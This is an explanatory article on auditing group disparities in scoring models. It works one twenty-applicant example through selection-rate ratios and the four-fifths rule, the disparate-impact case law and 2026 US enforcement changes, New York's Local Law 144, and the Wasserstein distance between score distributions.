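# Measuring group disparities in model scores: distances between score distributions compared with selection-rate ratio tests

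## Scores, thresholds and the comparison of two groups

Banks, employers, insurers and courts use statistical models that give each person a numerical score, which they consider when they lend, hire, set a premium or decide on bail. A group disparity in such a model is a difference between two groups, such as women and men, in their scores or in the decisions that follow. An auditor can measure it by choosing a pass mark and comparing the share of each group that reaches it, which is how the four-fifths rule in US employment law works. The auditor can also compare the two groups' full score distributions, for instance with the Wasserstein distance.

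Credit scoring shows why it can be useful to compare score distributions directly. The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) describes credit scoring as a statistical technology that quantifies the credit risk of a current or prospective borrower. Lenders use it to judge applications, find new customers and manage existing accounts. Each use may have its own threshold, or none. A lender with a new scoring model can therefore have good reason to compare two groups of customers but no single decision to test.

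### Twenty people on a ruler

Suppose a model scores twenty job applicants from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better for the applicant. Ten belong to the protected group, the group that may be at a disadvantage. The other ten form the unprotected group, used for comparison.

- Unprotected: 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 70, 70, 80, 90
- Protected: 20, 30, 40, 50, 50, 60, 60, 60, 70, 70

Each applicant has a score, and the employer selects everyone whose score is at or above a threshold. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who are selected.

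| Threshold | Selection rate, unprotected | Selection rate, protected |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 50 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 60 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 70 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 80 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 90 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

With the threshold at 60, the employer selects six of the ten unprotected applicants and five of the ten protected ones. At 70, it selects four unprotected applicants and two protected ones. Everyone passes at a threshold of 20 or lower and nobody passes above 90, so the groups have equal selection rates at both extremes, even if their rates differ in between.

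A group's distribution function F(t) is the share of its members with scores at or below t. In the example, F(60) is 0.6 for the unprotected group and 0.8 for the protected group. The distribution function and the selection rates contain the same information. If the score is so fine-grained that nobody scores exactly t, the selection rate at t is 1 − F(t). In the example, some people score exactly 60, so the selection rate at 60 is 1 minus the share scoring strictly below 60. This gives 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 for the unprotected group and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the protected group.

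Conventions differ on whether to accept people who score exactly at the threshold. In *Standardized Interpretable Fairness Measures for Continuous Risk Scores*, Becker, Dumitrasc and Broelemann (2024) accept only people strictly above it. Under their rule, a threshold of 60 would select 0.4 and 0.2 of the two groups, the rates that the table gives for 70. The choice can change selection rates a lot when scores come in round numbers, but it makes no difference when they are continuous.

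A quantile is the score of the person a given fraction of the way along a group lined up from lowest to highest score. Formally, the quantile at p is the lowest score x for which F(x) is at least p. With ten people in each group, the quantile at p = 0.5 is the fifth person's score, which is 60 in the unprotected group and 50 in the protected group. At p = 0.8 the two scores are 70 and 60. Selection rates are shares of people, while quantiles are in points of score, and this difference in units carries over to the measures built on them. *Wasserstein-based fairness interpretability framework for machine learning models* (Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues, 2020) gives a familiar example. Social studies that compare women's median income with men's are comparing quantiles, so the result is an amount of money.

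The density describes how concentrated people are around each score. For a large population it is a smooth curve with a total area of 1, and the area under the curve between two scores is the share of people who score between them. The area to the left of t is F(t). Ten people are too few for a smooth curve, but a bar chart shows the same information. The protected group's tallest bar is at 60, where three people scored.

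Some scores run in the opposite direction from the one in this example. Charpentier (2022) points out in *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* that a lender's model often predicts default, so a high score counts against the applicant, while a commercial credit score usually rises as the risk falls. Anyone comparing results across papers should first check the direction of the scores, because reversing the scale changes which group appears to be ahead.

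### Demographic parity for one decision and for a whole score

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the condition that belonging to a group makes no difference to how often people succeed. For one yes-or-no decision it is one equation:

P(selected | protected) = P(selected | unprotected)

P(selected | protected) is the share of the protected group that the decision-maker selects. Charpentier's toy data set has eight people in one group and sixteen in the other, and a single threshold selects two of the eight and twelve of the sixteen. The selection rates are therefore 25% and 75%, so parity fails.

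For a score the condition covers the whole distribution function:

F(t | protected) = F(t | unprotected), for every t

This is one equation for each possible threshold. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019) named the condition strong demographic parity in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*. *A Canonical Data Transformation for Achieving Inter- and Within-group Fairness* (2023) uses the name threshold invariant demographic parity for the same idea.

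In the twenty-person example, the selection rates differ at all seven thresholds in the table, so the score also fails the stronger condition. A difference at one threshold would have been enough to fail it, but equal rates at one threshold do not imply equal rates at others. For example, suppose one group of four people has scores of 20, 30, 80 and 90, and another has scores of 40, 50, 60 and 70. At a threshold of 60, half of each group passes, so an auditor who checked only that threshold would find no disparity. At 80, half of the first group still passes, but nobody in the second does. At 40, half of the first group and all of the second pass.

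Average scores would not have helped the auditor either, since both groups of four average 55. Charpentier calls equal averages the weak form of demographic parity, because equal distributions imply equal averages but not the reverse. Jiang and colleagues note that equal mean scores are nonetheless a common substitute for constraints on the decisions themselves, which are hard to build into a model's training.

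The strong form also covers future decisions, because if a score is statistically independent of group, any decision that applies the same threshold to both groups is independent of group too. This result appears in *Classification*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness and machine learning. Using separate thresholds can remove parity that the score had or create parity that it lacked. Charpentier uses separate thresholds to bring both toy groups to a rate of 50%.

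Demographic parity has well-known weaknesses. Even a perfect predictor violates it if the groups repay loans at different rates. *Classification* gives the example of a company that could meet it while hiring carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. The poor performance of the carelessly hired employees would later seem to confirm that their group performs worse. Error-rate parity addresses part of this problem by comparing only people with the same true outcome, such as everyone who repaid. Calibration instead requires that people with the same score have the same rate of the true outcome, whatever their group.

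### Why there may be no threshold to test

In decision theory, a threshold follows from the costs of mistakes. If the score is a probability of repayment and a wrong approval costs as much as a wrong refusal, the best threshold is 0.5. In lending it is higher, because a lender loses far more on a default than it earns in interest on a good loan. *Classification* assumes, for illustration, that a bad loan costs six times what a good one brings in. The lender then breaks even on an applicant whose chance of repaying is 6/7, about 86%, and should refuse anyone below that. If the ratio were three, the threshold would be 75%. An auditor who does not know the costs cannot work out the threshold, and sometimes no one has set one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which tests methods for training fairer classifiers, takes its threshold from a table of error costs or a regulatory rule if either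 exists, and otherwise chooses it using a preliminary model and validation data.

A score's developer and its user are often different organisations. Becker and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a score for the risk of reoffending that one organisation developed to support the decisions of others. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) discusses early-warning scores for students in systems that an outside vendor controls. In such cases, the developer does not make the decisions and may not have data on who belongs to which group.

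Miroshnikov and colleagues, who work at the US lender Discover Financial Services, report that lenders often have no fixed threshold when they select a model and review its fairness. A lender's data scientists choose the model on its performance across all thresholds. Its compliance staff, who may use the protected attribute or a proxy for it only for compliance purposes, often assess the full score distribution because later lending strategies may depend on it.

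The threshold can also change while the model and the applicants stay the same. An employer with the twenty applicants above would set it at 60 to fill eleven vacancies, at 70 to fill six, and at 80 to fill two. At 80, both people hired come from the unprotected group.

Thresholds also change when policy changes. Fannie Mae, which buys a large share of US home loans from lenders, long required a credit score of at least 620. From 16 November 2025, it removed that minimum for new applications in its automated underwriting software and replaced it with a standard based on the software's own assessment of credit risk (*Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes*, 2025). Loans that lenders underwrite by hand still have to meet a minimum score (*Lender Letter LL-2026-06*, 2026). The same borrower's score therefore faces a cut-off in manual underwriting but not in automated underwriting,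 and an audit of selection rates at 620 no longer describes the rule that the software applies.

A score may also set a price. Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) divides borrowers into nine bands by credit score and gives the fee for each. For a home-purchase loan with a term of more than 15 years and a loan-to-value ratio of 75.01% to 80%, the fee rises from 0.375% of the loan for scores of 780 and above to 2.750% for scores of 639 and below. On a $300,000 loan, those fees are $1,125 and $8,250, before any waivers or other adjustments. Two groups could therefore have identical approval rates but pay quite different fees.

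Becker and colleagues conclude that in cases like these a full assessment has to summarise disparities across the entire score range. That is persuasive for prices, since almost every part of the scale affects what someone's loan costs. It is less obvious for a threshold that moves within narrow limits, because an employer who always sets it between 60 and 70 has little reason to care how the groups compare at 30.

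### Disparity and unfairness

Real scores differ considerably between groups. *Classification* plots the credit scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, of the 174,047 people in the data behind the Federal Reserve Board's report who have both a score and a repayment record. The distribution functions of the White, Black, Hispanic and Asian groups are clearly separated. In *Credit Access in the United States*, Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2026) linked credit-bureau and census records for the whole US population. They found that by age 25 scores already differ widely by race, class and the place where people grew up, and that these gaps last through life.

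"Disparity" is the right word for such findings because it claims no more than a measured difference, which is why Becker and colleagues prefer "disparity measure" to "fairness measure". A gap in selection rates can come from a decision-maker who holds group membership against people, or from an inequality that arose long before anyone applied, and one cannot tell which from the scores and decisions alone. Bakker and colleagues trace the credit-score gaps mainly to missed payments in early adulthood, which took much more than comparing two distributions. Even then, whether the gaps count as bias can depend on the definition used. In an earlier version of *Credit Access in the United States*, tests under alternative definitions of algorithmic bias gave results in opposite directions. Whether a disparity is unfair is a separate, moral question, which Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan leave to another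 chapter, *Relative notions of fairness*.

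## How selection-rate ratio tests work

A selection-rate ratio is the protected group's selection rate divided by the unprotected group's. In the twenty-person example, a threshold of 60 selects five of the ten protected applicants and six of the ten unprotected ones, so the ratio is 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning that a selection procedure works substantially to the disadvantage of one race, sex or ethnic group. The ratio in the example is just above 0.8.

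### From a decision to a ratio

Before computing a ratio, the auditor must choose its inputs, starting with which decision to test. Suppose the employer interviews everyone who scores at least 50 and then hires the interviewees who score at least 60. Eight unprotected and seven protected applicants get an interview, a ratio of 0.875. Six of those eight and five of those seven are then hired, which gives rates of 0.75 and 0.71 and a ratio of 0.95. The ratio for the whole process is the product of the two, 0.83. Because the ratios multiply, a process can fail the rule even though every stage passes. For example, two stages with ratios of 0.85 give an overall ratio of 0.72.

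The selection-rate ratio also depends on who is counted as an applicant. In the worked example, it is 0.83 if the auditor counts everyone who applied and 0.95 if the auditor starts from the interview list. In practice, the right pool can be much harder to determine. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of testing whether women are at a disadvantage in the hiring of firefighters for Brooklyn. The comparison could be with the population of Brooklyn, where the firefighters serve, or with that of all New York City, where the applicants come from. Some plaintiffs have lost their cases because they chose too broad a population.

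The auditor also chooses the groups. The four-fifths rule compares each race, sex or ethnic group with the group that has the highest selection rate, so an employer with applicants from five ethnic groups has four ratios to check. The twenty-person example has only two groups, and the unprotected group has the higher rate at every threshold in the table.

| Threshold | Selection-rate ratio | Four-fifths rule | Rate gap | Protected rejection rate ÷ unprotected rejection rate |
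|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.90 | passes | 0.1 | undefined |
| 40 | 0.89 | passes | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 0.875 | passes | 0.1 | 1.50 |
| 60 | 0.83 | passes | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 70 | 0.50 | fails | 0.2 | 1.33 |
| 80 | 0 | fails | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 90 | 0 | fails | 0.1 | 1.11 |

The same model scoring the same applicants passes the test at four thresholds and fails it at three, so the result can depend on how many vacancies the employer has to fill.

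### Approvals, rejections and small rates

The rate gap is the unprotected group's selection rate minus the protected group's. It is 0.1 at a threshold of 50 and 0.1 again at 90, yet the ratio is 0.875 in the first case and 0 in the second. The reason is easy to see if the ratio is written in terms of the gap:

ratio = 1 − (rate gap ÷ unprotected selection rate)

A decision therefore fails the rule when the gap between the two groups' selection rates is more than a fifth of the unprotected group's rate. A gap of half a percentage point is too large if employers select 2% of unprotected applicants, but a gap of almost 20 points is allowed if they select nearly all of them.

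The selection-rate ratio is a poor guide when most people succeed. Suppose a lender approves 98% of unprotected applicants and 96% of protected ones. The ratio is 0.98, which looks close to equal treatment. But the lender refuses 2% of unprotected applicants and 4% of protected ones, so a protected applicant is twice as likely to be refused. The lender could cut the protected group's approval rate to 78.4% and still meet the four-fifths rule, although it would then refuse that group almost eleven times as often as the other.

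Watkins and colleagues make the general point that replacing "yes" with "no" in the formula produces a different measure, and the last column of the table shows how much the two differ. In the twenty-person example, the disparity in selections grows as the threshold rises, but the disparity in rejections is greatest at the bottom of the scale, where the only person rejected at a threshold of 30 comes from the protected group. Neither version is correct in general. Comparing who gets selected seems natural for scarce jobs, while comparing who is turned away makes more sense for a basic bank account, which most people can expect to be given. An auditor should at least report both.

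When selection rates are low, one person can change the test's result. At a threshold of 80, the employer hires two unprotected applicants and no protected ones. If one protected applicant had scored ten points more, the ratio would have been 0.5 instead of 0, and if two had, it would have been 1. Larger pools do not help much if the rates are low enough. A firm that hires ten of 1,000 unprotected applicants and seven of 1,000 protected ones has a ratio of 0.7. One more protected hire would raise the ratio to 0.8, and the firm would pass. A confidence interval around either ratio would be very wide.

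### Where the four-fifths rule came from

The rule first appeared in an official document in October 1972, in California's guidelines on employee selection. A panel of 32 professionals had devised it for the state's Fair Employment Practice Commission. Six years later, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures brought the rule into federal practice. They were adopted jointly by the Civil Service Commission, the Departments of Labor and Justice, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the federal laws against job discrimination.

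No statistical theory singles out 0.8, and courts have questioned the figure since the 1980s. Falling below it mattered in practice because the Guidelines treat a selection procedure with an adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it, for example by showing that applicants' scores predict job performance. Employers do not have to validate a procedure that has no adverse impact. Employers and investigators could therefore use the ratio as a cheap first check on whether an expensive validation study was needed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a hostile account by the Justice Department's legal advisers, counts 34 "essential" documentation requirements for the type of study that links scores to job performance.

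The Guidelines allow exceptions to the 0.8 threshold. A ratio above 0.8 can still indicate adverse impact if the difference in selection rates is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not indicate adverse impact if the difference is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant.

### The rule and the law of disparate impact

Disparate impact is a much broader legal idea than the selection-rate ratio test. The Supreme Court read it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that such requirements could be unlawful even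 if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

Congress wrote the procedure into Title VII in 1991, and the Office of Legal Counsel sets it out in three steps. The complainant must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

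A ratio can help with only the first step, and it is not enough on its own. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that the better jobs went mostly to white employees and the cannery jobs mostly to nonwhite employees. The Supreme Court held that this disparity alone did not establish a case because the workers had not shown which hiring practice caused it.

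Courts can also use other statistics, and Watkins and colleagues report that they give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule. The two can easily disagree. At a threshold of 70, the employer in the example hires four unprotected applicants and two protected ones, for a ratio of 0.5. If the employer had chosen six of the twenty applicants by lottery, a split at least that uneven would have occurred about 63% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. If another employer has 50,000 applicants in each group and selects 60% of one and 58.5% of the other, the ratio is 0.975, well above 0.8, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large between groups of that size.

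### How machine learning adopted the ratio

Researchers who study fairness in machine learning often call the ratio "disparate impact". Watkins and colleagues quote a definition under which a data set has disparate impact if the minority group's rate of favourable outcomes is at most 0.8 times the majority's. They argue that this definition mistakes one rule of thumb for a whole body of law, and they trace how the term's meaning changed as it moved from law to machine learning.

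The regulation describes what enforcement agencies look for in hiring. Researchers removed the reference to agencies, which turned a working rule into a definition, and removed the employment setting, which extended it to any favourable outcome, such as a loan. They then reduced several racial and ethnic groups to two, and used the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest selection rate.

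Comparing each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate can reverse a verdict. Suppose an employer selects 45% of the majority group, 60% of one minority and 40% of another. The second minority passes with a ratio of 0.89 when compared with the majority, but fails with a ratio of 0.67 when compared with the highest rate, as the regulation provides. The majority also fails under the regulation, with a ratio of 0.75. This result would be missed under the machine-learning definition, which always uses the majority as the reference group.

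Watkins and colleagues found that popular fairness software includes the metric and lets users compute it without seeing any of the legal context. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) still calls the four-fifths rule the dominant US legal test for adverse impact. Barach presents a method for auditing hiring decisions one at a time, and reports that correcting the decisions it flags raises the ratio but does not bring it to "legal parity". Title VII does not define a ratio that counts as legal parity. An employer can lose a case with a ratio above 0.8, or win with a ratio below it by showing that the practice is job-related.

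The critique is persuasive about courts. Watkins and colleagues go further and call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding of disparate impact, but they deliberately leave aside its use by regulators outside court. Calculating the ratio made sense for an employer who wanted to avoid an EEOC investigation. How much sense it still makes depends on whether an agency is still checking for such disparities, which has become doubtful.

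### Local Law 144 and continuous scores

New York City uses the ratio in Local Law 144, which the City Council passed in November 2021. The law requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates for jobs or promotion to obtain a bias audit from an independent auditor every year. The audit must cover sex and race or ethnicity, separately and in combination, so that Black women, for example, have their own figure.

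For a tool that gives a yes or no, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and divides it by the highest group's rate, as under the four-fifths rule. Many tools give a score instead, so New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had to decide which quantity to use in the ratio. *Local Law 144* (Filippi, Zannone and colleagues, 2023) describes the department's two attempts.

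The first draft compared mean scores. This has some logic, because if a selected candidate counts as 1 and a rejected one as 0, a group's mean is its selection rate. But the mean of scores from 0 to 100 is not a selection rate. In the twenty-person example, the means are 51 for the protected group and 60 for the unprotected group, a ratio of 0.85. If the tool's developer subtracted 20 points from every score, the means would be 31 and 40, and the ratio would fall to 0.775, below 0.8. The applicants' ranking would be the same, and an employer who lowered the threshold by 20 points would hire the same people.

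The department withdrew that version. The final rule requires the auditor to find the median score of the whole sample and compare the share of each group that scores above it. This tests the tool as if the employer selected the top half of the candidates. Shifting every score by the same number of points no longer changes the result, since everyone stays on the same side of the median.

The ratio can depend on how ties at the median are counted. In the twenty-person example, the median is 60 and five people scored exactly that. If those five don't count as above the median, four of the ten unprotected applicants and two of the ten protected ones do, and the ratio is 0.50. If they are included, the counts are six and five, and the ratio is 0.83. Filippi and colleagues describe the rule as the proportion above the median, but their formula includes scores equal to it. For a tool that rates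 candidates from one to five, this choice could easily decide the result.

Local Law 144 does not set a minimum ratio. An employer must have the figures calculated, but a low ratio does not break this law, so Barach's reference to a "failing audit" makes sense only under the 0.8 threshold from federal practice. Filippi and colleagues also use that threshold, while noting that the city did not adopt it. Their main objection to both versions is that a single comparison at the mean or the median can miss differences elsewhere in the score distribution.

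### US enforcement in late 2026

Federal agencies have largely turned against disparate impact. In Executive Order 14281, signed on 23 April 2025, President Trump told them to stop enforcing it. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that receive federal money.

On 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel advised the EEOC that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional. Its main objection is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. The standard example is New Haven's fire department, which discarded the results of a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better, and lost in the Supreme Court for doing so. The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.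 It would treat aptitude tests and similar requirements as job-related unless they were shown to be arbitrary. Complainants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative exists. The Justice Department told businesses that using such tests would not violate Title VII simply because the results differ between groups.

The worry about incentives is serious, since the quickest way to raise a low ratio is to change who gets hired. But it is a weaker argument against the ratio test in particular, because the four-fifths rule tolerates a considerable gap and an employer below 0.8 could always keep a test by validating it. Much therefore depends on how burdensome validation is. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, takes the opposite view to the Justice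 Department, arguing that it is right to ask whether a screening tool measures what the job requires and that disparate-impact law is one of the few existing ways to hold employers accountable for automated hiring. The Justice Department based part of its reasoning on voting-rights cases, and according to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, no one has yet tested that reasoning in an employment case.

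The Guidelines were still in force when the Office of Legal Counsel wrote. Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports that the EEOC's regulatory agenda lists a final rule to rescind them and a proposed rule to end the related record-keeping. Ogletree, a law firm, cautions that the agenda states intent and does not change the law. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that by October 2026 the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidance on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. That description fits the Uniform Guidelines. Ending the record-keeping may matter as much as rescinding the Guidelines, because nobody can calculate a selection rate afterwards if the employer did not record who applied.

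Other changes go in the same direction. In July the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports that larger employers have filed since 1966 on the make-up of their workforces (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Selection rates could never be calculated from those reports, because they count employees and not applicants, but the agency used them to decide where to look. On 28 October the EEOC rescinded its 2012 guidance on the use of arrest and conviction records in hiring, with immediate effect.

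In credit, Watkins and colleagues explain, a lender may have to show regulators that its model is the least discriminatory of those that serve its business well enough, which requires some measure of disparity for each candidate model. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which oversees many nonbank lenders, has given up disparate-impact cases, which it considers beyond its authority, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. Appel (2026), in *FTC pares back disparate impact*, reported the change on 11 August. The decision covers the FTC's own cases, and banks answer to other regulators.

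Title VII remains in force. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* stresses that the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) adds that private claims and claims under state law survive. Private suits were always likely to do much of the enforcement, since the EEOC receives more than 88,000 complaints a year but filed only about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the fiscal year to September 2026, according to the law firm Littler.

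Age discrimination is the least affected, because the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left it out. In *Mobley v. Workday*, the best-known case about automated hiring, a court has preliminarily certified a nationwide group of people who allege age discrimination in algorithmic screening.

Plaintiffs in these suits can use a selection-rate ratio as evidence, but Title VII doesn't require one, and they can also rely on a significance test. Local Law 144 still requires a New York employer with an automated screening tool to have an impact ratio for every group each year, whatever the federal agencies do.

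## The Wasserstein distance between two groups' scores

The Wasserstein distance compares two groups' scores without a threshold. It is the smallest average number of points by which people's scores would have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. It is also called the earth mover's distance, after the problem of shovelling one heap of sand into the shape of another. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) explains it as the least total work needed to reshape the heap, where the work of moving one unit of sand equals the distance it travels. With scores, the sand represents a group of people and the ground represents the score scale.

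### Moving one group's scores onto the other's

In the twenty-person example, an auditor has to turn the unprotected group's ten scores into the protected group's ten. Any pairing of the two lists will do this, but some move the scores farther than necessary. If the auditor pairs the highest unprotected score with the lowest protected one, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on, scores move by 27 points on average. Sorting both lists from lowest to highest and pairing them in order gives the smallest average move.

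| Place in group | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Protected | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Difference | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The differences add up to 90, so the Wasserstein distance, or W1 for short, is 9 points.

Pairing the scores in sorted order gives the smallest possible total distance. Suppose scores of 30 and 90 have to become 20 and 70. Moving 30 to 20 and 90 to 70 covers 30 points in total, while moving 30 to 70 and 90 to 20 covers 110. Whenever the lower of two scores is paired with the higher target, swapping their targets never increases the total, and repeating such swaps eventually produces the sorted pairing. Other pairings can tie with it. For example, scores of 30 and 40 can become 20 and 30 by moving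 10 points each, or the 30 can stay in place while the 40 moves 20 points.

Real groups are rarely the same size, so the general definition uses shares of people. A transport plan γ gives, for each pair of scores x and y, the share γ(x, y) of the first group that moves from x to y. The departures have to add up to the first group's distribution and the arrivals to the second's. Then

W1 = the minimum, over all such plans, of Σ |x − y| · γ(x, y)

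with an integral instead of a sum if the scores are continuous. Jiang and colleagues credit this form of the problem to Kantorovich, who published it in 1942. In Monge's original version, from 1781, everything at one place had to go to the same destination.

For scores on a single scale, nobody has to search for the best plan, because keeping people in order is always optimal. That gives a simpler formula:

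W1 = ∫₀¹ |Q_U(p) − Q_P(p)| dp

Here Q_U(p) is the unprotected group's quantile at p and Q_P(p) is the protected group's. The formula makes the same comparison as the table, but at every fraction p between 0 and 1 instead of at ten places.

Suppose one group has two people, with scores of 40 and 80, and the other has three, with scores of 30, 50 and 70. W1 compares 40 with 30 for the bottom third of each group, 40 with 50 for the next sixth, 80 with 50 for the sixth after that, and 80 with 70 for the top third. The differences are 10, 10, 30 and 10 points, and weighting them by those shares gives a W1 of about 13.3. The person who scored 40 is matched partly with 30 and partly with 50, which Monge's version would not have allowed.

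Calculating the Wasserstein distance takes little more than sorting the scores, and it works even if the two groups have no score in common. Jiang and colleagues give the second property as a reason for choosing the measure, since two samples of continuous scores usually share no values.

### The average rate gap

The selection rates lead to the same 9 points. Picture both distribution functions on one graph, with the score along the bottom and the share of the group up the side. The difference between the two quantiles at p is the horizontal gap between the curves at height p, so adding up these gaps over all heights gives the area between the curves. One can also measure that area in vertical slices:

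W1 = ∫ |F_U(t) − F_P(t)| dt

The vertical gap at t equals the size of the rate gap, |Δ(t)|, except possibly where several people have the same score. These exceptions are single points, so they don't change the area.

In the twenty-person example, the rate gap is 0.1 for thresholds above 20 and up to 60, 0.2 above 60 and up to 80, and 0.1 above 80 and up to 90. The area is therefore 40 × 0.1 + 20 × 0.2 + 10 × 0.1 = 9.

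Dividing the area by the length of the scale gives the average difference between the groups' selection rates over all possible thresholds. If the same scores ran from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 100, W1 would be 0.09, an average difference of 9 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues proved that, for scores between 0 and 1, W1 equals the expected difference in selection rates at a threshold drawn uniformly at random. Becker and colleagues divide W1 by the length of the score range so that the same interpretation applies to any bounded score.

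The average gap depends on which thresholds are included. Nobody in the example scores below 20 or above 90, so the rate gap is zero outside those limits. Over thresholds from 20 to 90, the average gap is 9/70, or about 0.13. An auditor comparing two models on the same scale should therefore average over the full scale for both, not over the range of scores that occurred in each sample.

Jiang and colleagues also show that W1 measures how many decisions would change if someone removed the disparity. Suppose the auditor moved the unprotected group's scores as in the table. The applicant who drops from 90 to 70 gets a different decision only if the threshold lies between those two scores, and a random threshold between 0 and 100 falls there with probability 0.2. For an applicant who moves 10 points, the probability is 0.1. The average over the ten applicants is 0.09, so on average about 9%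 of the group would get a different decision.

If the score is a yes or no, coded as 1 or 0, W1 equals the gap between the two groups' selection rates. With a threshold of 60, six unprotected applicants and five protected ones have a 1. One unprotected applicant in ten has to move from 1 to 0 to make the distributions match, so the distance is 0.1. *Distributionally Fair Stochastic Optimization using Wasserstein Distance* (2024) contains a general proof that the Wasserstein measure and the demographic-parity gap are equivalent for yes-or-no outcomes.

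W1 is one of a family of distances. Another, W2, is the square root of the average squared difference, so it gives more weight to large differences. In the twenty-person example, W2 is about 10.5 points. W2 lacks W1's link to selection rates. Miroshnikov and colleagues chose W1 as their main measure because it lets them switch freely between thresholds and quantiles.

### Zero distance and equal averages

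If W1 is zero, the two groups have the same selection rate at every threshold. Gaps between the two distribution functions always add to the area, so they cannot cancel each other. If the functions differ at some score, they also differ over at least a short stretch just above it, which makes the area positive. W1 = 0 is therefore the same condition as strong demographic parity. A small W1, however, does not guarantee a small gap in selection rates at every threshold. If everyone in one group scores 60 and everyone in the other scores 59, W1 is one point, but an employer with a threshold of 60 selects all of the first group and nobody from the second.

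The difference between the groups' mean scores is a weaker measure. It averages the quantile differences with their signs, while W1 averages their sizes, so

|mean_U − mean_P| ≤ W1

In the twenty-person example, the unprotected applicant scores at least as high as the protected applicant in every pair in the table. W1 therefore equals the difference between the group means of 60 and 51, which is 9 points. The two earlier groups of four, with scores of 20, 30, 80 and 90 and of 40, 50, 60 and 70, have equal means, but W1 is 20 because the scores in every pair are 20 points apart.

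One outlier can make two groups' mean scores equal even when most of their scores differ. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang et al., 2023) gives an example in which four of the five people in one group score 0.4 and the fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both groups average 0.5, but a threshold of 0.45 excludes 80% of the first group and nobody from the second. W1 is 0.16, which is the average distance of the first group's scores from 0.5, since four people are 0.1 away and one is 0.4 away.

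### When each group is ahead on part of the scale

W1 has no sign, so it does not show which group is behind. Miroshnikov and colleagues therefore split it into two parts. The positive part covers the quantiles at which the unprotected group is ahead, and the negative part covers those at which the protected group is ahead. Splitting by threshold gives the same two numbers. If a higher score is better, they satisfy

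W1 = positive part + negative part

mean_U − mean_P = positive part − negative part

The two groups of four have distribution functions that cross. In this example, the group with scores of 20, 30, 80 and 90 is the unprotected one.

| Threshold | Selection rate, unprotected | Selection rate, protected | Rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.75 | 1.00 | −0.25 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
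| 60 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 90 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.25 |

Each row applies to a ten-point range of thresholds. The negative gaps contribute 10 points to W1 and the positive gaps another 10. A lender that approves most applicants would favour the protected group, while an employer with few vacancies would favour the unprotected one. The net figure of zero would not reflect the protected group's disadvantage with that employer.

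This pattern can occur without a difference in averages. In a simulation by Miroshnikov and colleagues, the model's only input has the same mean in both groups but a wider spread in the protected group, and the distance between the two groups' scores has both a positive and a negative part.

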